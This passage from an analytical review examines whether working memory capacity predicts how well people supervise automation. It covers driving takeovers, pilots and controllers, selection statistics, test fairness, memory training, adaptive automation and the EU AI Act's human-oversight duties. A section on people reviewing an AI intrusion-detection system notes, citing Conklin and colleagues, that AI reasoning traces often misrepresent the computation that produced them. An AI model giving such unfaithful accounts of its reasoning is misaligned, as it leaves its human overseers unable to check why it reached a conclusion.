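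*Highly automated driving* summarizes an earlier takeover study by Peng and colleagues, in which working memory predicted takeover performance when drivers had no other task. When they did have one, cognitive flexibility predicted how steadily they kept their lane. These results fit poorly with the idea that capacity matters most when people are busy. In the newer study, however, everyone had been reading, and working memory was the main predictor. The two studies measured performance differently, so their results need not conflict.

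Yan, Wang and He (2026), in *The Impact of Working Memory Capacity on Takeover Performance Among Older Drivers*, measured working memory capacity with OSPAN. Twelve younger and twelve older drivers supervised a simulated car that could steer and keep its distance but could not detect stationary objects. They faced four hazards with no alarm, while listening to a series of numbers and repeating the one before the latest. After taking over, older drivers with low capacity controlled the car worse than younger drivers, while older drivers with high capacity performed about as well as the younger ones.

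The comparison included too few drivers to support strong conclusions. If the older drivers had divided evenly, each group would have had six people, enough to reliably detect only an enormous difference. Finding no difference between the high-capacity older drivers and the younger ones is therefore weak evidence that they were equal. Yan and colleagues also formed the groups using a combination of OSPAN accuracy, response time and age, so the "low-capacity" drivers may have differed in more than capacity. The number task was also a memory task, which could have burdened low scorers more than an ordinary conversation would. Yan and colleagues' conclusion that older drivers still need cognitive tests to get a licence goes well beyond this evidence.

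Small samples are common in this area. Li (2025) gave 26 people the automated OSPAN and assessed their situation awareness during a takeover after 25 minutes of automated driving. In a sample of that size, an observed correlation of 0.43 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.70.

All of these drivers were in simulators, where nobody could be hurt. They probably expected something to go wrong within the hour, unlike someone on a familiar commute.

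### People overseeing AI

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine technician who monitors the security of nearly a thousand networked devices while also tracking other vessels. An AI system flags possible intrusions and gives a step-by-step reasoning trace that the technician is supposed to review. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the technician's workload from the submarine's own data. For example, tracking more than 15 vessels would count as a high load. The software would then hold back low-value alerts and show only the riskiest reasoning steps.

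The paper proposes a design and tests no participants. It is also about cognitive load, so it provides no evidence about working memory capacity. Even an experiment showing that busy reviewers miss more AI errors would not provide such evidence, because the load might affect everyone equally. Researchers would have to measure reviewers' capacity and see whether it predicts which errors they catch.

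Capacity could matter here because a reviewer may have to compare a claim near the end of a long trace with evidence near the beginning, or remember one alert while investigating another. But the trace stays on the screen, and rereading it may work as well as remembering it. Recognizing a false step may depend more on knowing about computer networks than on memory. Conklin and colleagues also point out that reasoning traces often misrepresent the computation that produced them, so a reviewer could remember and check every step and still not learn why the AI reached its conclusion.

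Sometimes there is too much to review. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot deal with 67% of them. If higher working memory capacity let a whole team work 10% faster, the share it could deal with would rise from 33% to about 36%, and reducing false alerts would help more.

The experiments with targeting aids are a closer guide, because some of them measured working memory and included wrong advice. But judging whether two units on a map are the closest pair takes seconds and no specialist knowledge, so these experiments are weak evidence about how well people would review an AI agent's work on a complicated security problem.

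### Does expertise make capacity matter less?

Experience could reduce the demands on working memory, because practised actions become automatic and an expert may recognize a familiar pattern where a beginner has to remember several facts. A controller who sees "a slow aircraft ahead of a fast one" has less to hold in mind than someone remembering two speeds, two altitudes and a distance. Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues suggest that automatic skills explain why tests of mental control predict basic flying less consistently than they predict communication.

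Automation complicates this argument because it tends to take over the routine work that experts can do with little thought. The person must still handle unusual events and failures, for which they may have no practised response. Capacity could therefore matter more to an expert who supervises an autopilot than to one who flies by hand. The pilot studies did not test supervision of an autopilot, so they can't confirm this.

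Some evidence suggests that skilled performance can withstand a decline in working memory. In an older review, Hardy and Parasuraman found that flight experience did not prevent most age-related decline in pilots' cognitive abilities. Yet these age-related differences barely predicted simulator performance or accident rates. Age differences in flight performance were clearest in communication with air traffic control, which is also where working memory is most clearly linked to performance.

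In a study of sleep loss, Huang and colleagues report that pilots' working memory deteriorated before their flight performance did. This may be because experienced pilots have spare capacity on a normal flight or can rely on automatic skills. In either case, they would be more vulnerable if something unusual happened while they were tired.

Several of the pilot studies controlled for experience, which can show that working memory capacity still predicts performance among equally experienced pilots. To find out whether capacity predicts performance less well among veterans than among beginners, researchers have to test the interaction between experience and capacity, which requires many participants.

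Comparing the correlation of 0.40 among pilots with the 0.43 among people using automation doesn't settle the matter either, because the tasks and tests were different and the pilot studies combined cadets with experienced captains. Experienced pilots also tend to be older, and those with the weakest skills may have left the profession.

A better study would follow trainees as they learn to supervise one system. If expertise replaces working memory, the correlation between initial OSPAN scores and performance should shrink with practice, though it would also shrink if everyone's performance reached the ceiling. The researchers would then introduce an unfamiliar automation failure. If the correlation returned, practice would have reduced the role of capacity only in situations the trainees had learned to handle.

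## Should working memory scores guide selection, training or design?

Even if practice eventually makes working memory matter less, employers have to choose trainees before they have had any practice. An employer can estimate the benefit of a test with the formula

expected gain in performance = correlation between test and performance × average test score of those hired,

where the gain and the average score are both in standard deviations above the average applicant.

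Suppose 100 people apply for 30 jobs, and the employer hires the 30 with the highest working memory scores. If scores follow a bell curve, those hired will average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With the correlation of 0.43 that Brady and colleagues found, their expected performance is 0.50 standard deviations above the average applicant's. With a more cautious correlation of 0.20, it is 0.23 above. The table shows the outcome for the 50 applicants who would do the job best.

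| Hiring method | Expected gain | Better applicants hired | Better applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 15 | 35 |
| Memory test, correlation 0.20 | 0.23 | 18 | 32 |
| Memory test, correlation 0.43 | 0.50 | 21 | 29 |

Even with the higher correlation, the employer rejects 29 of the 50 better applicants. This is still better than hiring at random, and with only 30 jobs, any method would reject at least 20 of them. These rejections are harder to justify if the employer uses the same score as a minimum standard. With 60 jobs to fill, the employer would leave 30 empty while turning away 29 capable people.

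The benefit also depends on having many more applicants than openings. An employer that must hire 90 of the 100 applicants gains at most 0.08 standard deviations. These gains are all in overall performance, and it is much less certain how much better the people hired would be at catching automation errors.

### What a memory test adds to existing tests

Armed forces already test their applicants, so a memory test is worth only what it adds. The correlation between performance and the best combination of the old tests and the new one is

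√[(B² + M² − 2BMC) / (1 − C²)],

where B is the existing battery's correlation with performance, M is the memory test's, and C is the correlation between the battery and the memory test.

Suppose the battery's correlation with performance (B) is 0.40 and its correlation with the memory test (C) is 0.50. If the memory test's correlation with performance (M) is 0.43, the combined correlation is 0.48, and hiring the top 30% of applicants on the combined score raises average performance among those hired by only 0.09 standard deviations compared with using the battery alone. If M is 0.20, the memory test adds nothing and the combined correlation stays at 0.40, because the test's overlap with the battery (0.40 × 0.50) fully accounts for its correlation with performance.

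The more encouraging evidence comes from *Evaluation of Tests of Processing Speed, Spatial Ability, and Working Memory* (Held and Carretta, 2013), which reviewed a US Navy test called Mental Counters. Three counters start at the same value, and small boxes appear one at a time above or below them. The person adds 1 to a counter when a box appears above it, subtracts 1 when a box appears below it, and reports the final values. Unlike OSPAN, the test has no separate distracting task.

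The US military's main entrance test is the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which includes the AFQT questions. The Air Force used ASVAB verbal and arithmetic scores to choose air traffic controllers. Adding Mental Counters to these scores raised their correlation with performance in simulated control-tower work by 0.05 for basic operations and 0.10 for advanced ones. Among 815 Navy operations specialists, who plot a ship's position and update information about targets, adding Mental Counters raised the correlation with training performance from 0.71 to 0.76.

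When an employer hires the top-scoring 30% of applicants, raising the correlation between test scores and performance by 0.05 improves expected performance by only 0.06 standard deviations. That gain could still be worthwhile, because failed trainees are expensive. In *Attention Control Measures Improve the Prediction of Performance in Navy Trainees*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate for two other tests, of speed and spatial ability. According to that estimate, raising the correlation by 0.02 would prevent 15 failures per 1,000 trainee controllers, saving $1.5 million at $100,000 per trainee.

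Their own results for working memory were less encouraging. They tested 119 student air traffic controllers, 293 student pilots and 78 student flight officers, using Mental Counters and a version of rotation span. Adding either test to the existing selection tests and a set of attention tests did not significantly improve the prediction of training results. Only about a third of the controllers finished the course without an academic setback, and doing so correlated at 0.23 with Mental Counters scores. Among the pilots, neither memory test was detectably related to flight or classroom results.

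The two sets of results may be compatible. Held and Carretta examined what Mental Counters added to the ASVAB alone, while Burgoyne and colleagues also gave people attention tests. One of these tests correlated with Mental Counters at 0.52 among the controllers, so the attention tests could have accounted for some of what Mental Counters would otherwise have predicted. The Navy samples were also small, so an increase of 0.05 could easily have gone undetected.

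The Navy had already selected these trainees, which makes every test look less predictive. The controllers' AFQT scores had a standard deviation of about 12, compared with 29 among American youth in general. Correcting for this raised the correlation between Mental Counters and finishing without a setback from 0.23 to 0.39, but it raised the AFQT's from 0.26 to 0.56. A new test can therefore seem to predict about as well as an old one only because the employer has already used the old one to choose the people in the study.

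Attention tests are an obvious alternative, since Mashburn and colleagues found in their online study that these tests predicted multitasking even with scores on knowledge tests held constant. In the Navy study, adding them to the AFQT raised the accuracy of predicting which controllers would fail out of the course from 76.8% to 82.1%, but that analysis included only 56 trainees, so the improvement amounts to three people. About three-quarters of all the controllers did not fail out, so predicting that nobody would fail out would have been nearly as accurate as using the AFQT alone. Selective visual arrays, which partly measures memory, was the only attention test that contributed significantly.

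An older reason for scepticism is that working memory tests may add little to existing selection tests. Held and Carretta cite a study in which the factor common to a battery of cognitive tests, including working memory, correlated at 0.98 with the factor common to the ASVAB tests. Nye, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2020), in *More than g*, write that tests of specific abilities have consistently added little to tests of general ability in predicting job performance. They argue that performance-based tests, in which applicants carry out a practical task, can add more. In 2015 a National Academies committee advising the US Army recommended working memory capacity as a topic for basic research, not as an entrance test.

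### Who would a memory test exclude?

Under US guidelines, a common warning sign of unfairness is that one group's pass rate is less than 80% of another's. If a test has this effect, the employer must show that the test is valid and relevant to the job, and that the employer has explored alternatives. The military has more leeway, but its existing tests clearly produce gaps this large. For example, 58% of white enlisted sailors have scores that qualify them for air traffic control, compared with 25% of Black enlisted sailors.

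Held and Carretta expected Mental Counters to lower the barriers for women and some minority groups, but they present group differences only for other tests. Burgoyne and colleagues later found a gap of 0.67 standard deviations on Mental Counters between white trainees and a group of Black, Hawaiian and American Indian trainees, compared with 0.48 on the AFQT. If applicants differed by 0.67 and the employer set a cutoff that 30% of the white applicants passed, only about 12% of the other group would pass. Even a gap of 0.18 would put the second group's pass rate below 80% of the white applicants' rate.

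This doesn't establish that Mental Counters is less fair than the AFQT. Only 46 people in the second group took it, and the Navy had already used the AFQT to screen everyone, which would shrink the AFQT gap among those who remained. Rotation span showed almost no gap, but only ten people in the second group took it. The three attention tests had gaps of 0.15, 0.19 and 0.75. An employer has to check the particular test it plans to use, because tests of the same ability can have very different gaps.

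Older applicants would probably do worse on OSPAN. Leidheiser's older adults scored about one standard deviation below the students, so a cutoff that 30% of the students passed would admit only about 6% of the older group. That group had an average age of 70, and the gap between applicants aged 25 and 45 would be much smaller. But the US Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over, and an employer may have to show that a test that excludes them is based on a reasonable factor other than age. Older applicants also tend to have more experience, which a memory test doesn't measure.

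The Americans with Disabilities Act requires tests that screen out disabled people to be job-related and consistent with business necessity. EU law similarly requires employers to justify tests that put older or disabled applicants at a particular disadvantage. The American law also requires employers to make reasonable adjustments to how they give tests, but OSPAN is hard to adjust. Someone with dyscalculia, a specific difficulty with numbers, may fail the arithmetic despite having an excellent memory, and the usual adjustment, extra time, would let them rehearse the letters. Substituting symmetry span would be better, provided the employer knows how scores on the two tests compare.

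Practice and coaching could add to the unfairness. The usual instructions and practice items help less when some applicants have rehearsed for weeks. If preparation raised a score by half a standard deviation without changing how well the person would do the job, an average applicant's chance of scoring above a cutoff set for the top 30% would rise from 30% to 49%. Held and Carretta point out that software could generate new Mental Counters items for each person, but people could still learn a strategy. The fairest approach is therefore probably to give everyone the same advice and plenty of practice.

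### Training working memory

If training could raise working memory capacity, employers would have less need to reject people for lacking it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, tested such training with 38 people aged 18 to 22 from the Chinese Air Force. They randomly assigned 20 to memory training and 18 to a control task.

The training was dual n-back. Every three seconds, a square appeared on a grid while a voice spoke a number. People pressed one key if the square's position matched the one *n* steps earlier, and another if the number did. The software raised *n* when accuracy went above 85% and lowered it when accuracy fell below 75%. People trained for 40 minutes a day, six days a week, for two weeks, a total of eight hours.

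Everyone flew a demanding 30- to 45-minute mission in a flight simulator before and after the training. The researchers froze the simulator six times and asked 38 questions about the situation. The trained group answered significantly more questions correctly on the second flight, while the control group's scores did not detectably change. This was the study's strongest result (p < 0.001).

Training had a less clear effect on people's ratings of their own awareness. The trained group's average total rating rose from 24.6 to 28.4 and the control group's from 24.4 to 25.0, but the difference between these changes was not significant (p = 0.14). Of the rating's three parts, only the one about understanding the situation improved significantly more in the trained group (p = 0.046). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may not know what they have failed to notice, which is a good reason to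 give the factual questions more weight.

But the improvement on the factual questions is suspiciously large. The reported statistics imply that the two groups' average gains differed by about 1.6 standard deviations of individual gains, which would be a remarkable effect on flying from eight hours of matching squares and numbers. The trained group may also have expected to improve and tried harder. Zhou and colleagues did not give people OSPAN or any other untrained memory test, so it's unclear whether capacity itself improved. The pandemic also prevented a follow-up, so the benefit may not have lasted.

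Meta-analyses give little reason to expect working memory training to improve other skills. In a 2017 meta-analysis of n-back training, Anna Soveri and colleagues found moderate improvements on other versions of n-back, but very small ones on other working memory tasks and on fluid intelligence. A 2016 meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme covered several kinds of memory training. It found no convincing evidence of benefits for reasoning or other skills unlike those trained when the control group had also done some kind of training.

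A study of military personnel by Oshin Vartanian and colleagues (2021) is closer to supervisory control. The results given here come from a summary on the website of NeuroTracker, a company that sells training in tracking moving objects and so has no obvious reason to understate its benefits. Object-tracking training and dual n-back training both improved scores on working memory tests by 10% to 50%, but neither significantly improved performance on a simulation in which people do several cockpit tasks at once.

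Higher scores after training therefore do not necessarily mean better supervision. Even if the correlation of 0.43 were entirely due to capacity's effect on performance, raising capacity by half a standard deviation would improve performance by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Someone whose score rose only because they learned to group letters into threes would not supervise any better. A useful experiment would compare eight hours of n-back training with eight hours of practice handling automation failures in the simulator, since employers would have to choose between them.

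### Learning with different kinds of automation

Working memory could still affect how people learn the job. In *Expertise Development With Different Types of Automation*, Jipp had 61 novices control simulated air traffic over 16 trials, with either information or decision automation. Jipp expected information automation to slow learning, because people have to process the extra information while figuring out how the task works. Decision automation might instead encourage them to reason about the task.

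People performed better with practice and with decision automation, although decision automation increased the demands on general information processing at first. When they had only information automation, the demands on working memory increased later in learning. Working memory therefore seems to have mattered more as people gained experience with information automation, which complicates the idea that practice makes it matter less.

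An employer selecting trainees for such a system would therefore need to know how it is automated and whether the aim is fast early progress or good performance later. Trainees with low scores could learn faster with decision automation, but they might get too little practice at making the decisions themselves to cope if the automation later failed. Sixteen trials are also a short introduction compared with months of professional training.

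### Adjusting automation to the operator

An employer could give people with low scores more help instead of rejecting them. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* argues for going beyond operators' preferences to full individual customization. But memory scores would be a crude guide to who needs help. If the lower-scoring half of operators got extra support, 36% of the worse-performing half would not receive it at a correlation of 0.43 between scores and performance, and 44% would not at a correlation of 0.20.

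Saqer and Parasuraman (2014), in *Individual performance markers and working memory predict supervisory control proficiency*, studied which characteristics might be useful for this purpose. Participants did a simulated air defence task under low and high task load, manually or with a low or high level of automation. The automated aids engaged targets on their own and reported their actions by text message.

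Span scores did not predict overall performance, but they did predict how well people coordinated with the automation when its level did not match the task load. Having little help during a busy period would be one such mismatch. This is some evidence that high scorers cope better with badly matched automation, but it also suggests that memory scores would matter less if the automation matched the load.

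People's performance at the start of the experiment was a better guide because it predicted both their later performance and their use of the automation. The more skilled people underused the automation more, so an aid designed around their skill alone might offer help they would reject. Saqer and Parasuraman did not test automation that adapted to each person's scores, so their experiment identifies possible markers for tuning automation but does not show that such tuning works.

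Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested a system that responded to individual performance. Sixteen people supervised a drone and a ground robot in five-minute missions while answering radio calls and watching for changes on a map. In the adaptive condition, the software checked halfway through whether the person had noticed at least half of the changes so far. If not, it began identifying the drone's targets automatically. In the fixed condition, it began doing so at the same point for everyone.

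| Condition | Later map changes noticed | Workload rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 22.6% | 42.5 |
| Fixed aid | 42.9% | 32.5 |
| Adaptive aid | 57.8% | 23.8 |

The aid clearly helped, but the advantage of the adaptive version is puzzling. The aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so people received almost the same help in both conditions. Even if they had noticed every change in the other four missions, the average would have risen by less than 4 percentage points, not the 15 observed. Most of the difference must come from something other than giving the aid only to those who needed it, possibly chance.

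Parasuraman and colleagues also report that in one set of missions, the 13 people who got the adaptive aid caught up with the three who didn't need it. This is weak evidence of levelling, because the comparison group was very small and some of the 13 had probably been unlucky in the first half and would have improved without the aid.

Adjusting automation to an operator's current performance still makes more sense in principle than adjusting it to a memory score taken at hiring, because it can respond when a normally capable operator is tired or overloaded. But the system must first detect that the operator is struggling, which may be too late in a job where one missed conflict can be fatal.

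### Changes that help everyone

Other design changes don't require measuring the operator. Showing the raw data behind a recommendation, such as the fuel figures and storm delays, lets people check it without keeping everything in mind. In the Recommender experiment, the more detailed display made decisions faster and more accurate. But raw data can add clutter, and it helps only people who look at it. If the display removes much of the memory demand, selecting people by their OSPAN scores would help less.

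Lowering the degree of automation keeps people involved in decisions but can make routine work worse. Suppose that air traffic controllers perform 5 percentage points worse on routine cases with automation that only highlights conflicts between aircraft than with automation that resolves them, but 20 points better when the automation fails. If the automation is 80% reliable, the routine loss (0.8 × 5) equals the gain on failures (0.2 × 20). If it is 95% reliable, the lower degree of automation is worthwhile only if mishandling a failure does at least 4.75 times as much harm as mishandling a routine case. It might well, since a missed conflict can cause a collision and a clumsy routine instruction usually causes a delay.

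Limiting task load could have a larger effect than selection. Suppose operators handle 60% of automation failures correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If memory scores predicted this skill as well as they predict overall performance, hiring the top 30% of scorers would raise the average to between 63% and 68%. In the data from Griffiths and colleagues, the odds of catching a missed conflict were 1.75 times as high when perceived workload was one point lower, which would raise 60% to 72%. This second estimate assumes that workload caused the difference and that an employer can lower workload by a full point.

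Limiting load also costs money. Reducing the load from six drones per operator to four would raise the number of operators needed for 24 drones from four to six. With 20 applicants, the employer would have to hire the top 30% instead of the top 20%, which reduces the expected benefit of selection from 0.60 to 0.50 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.43. The extra salaries would probably matter more to the decision than this small loss.

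### The EU oversight duty

European law puts more emphasis on design and training than on selecting people by ability. Under the EU's AI Act, organizations that use high-risk AI systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Providers must design the systems so that these people can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias.

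These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as safety software for road traffic or electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it will not protect or constrain most of the drone operators this research is about.

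The Act doesn't call for a test of working memory or any other mental ability. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This reduces reliance on any one person's ability, though two people who both trust the system too much could make the same mistake.

The word "competence" leaves employers some room to decide what evidence they need. They could plant known errors in a simulation of the system and record which ones each person catches. An OSPAN score would be much less direct evidence, because someone can remember seven letters without understanding when the system is likely to be wrong.
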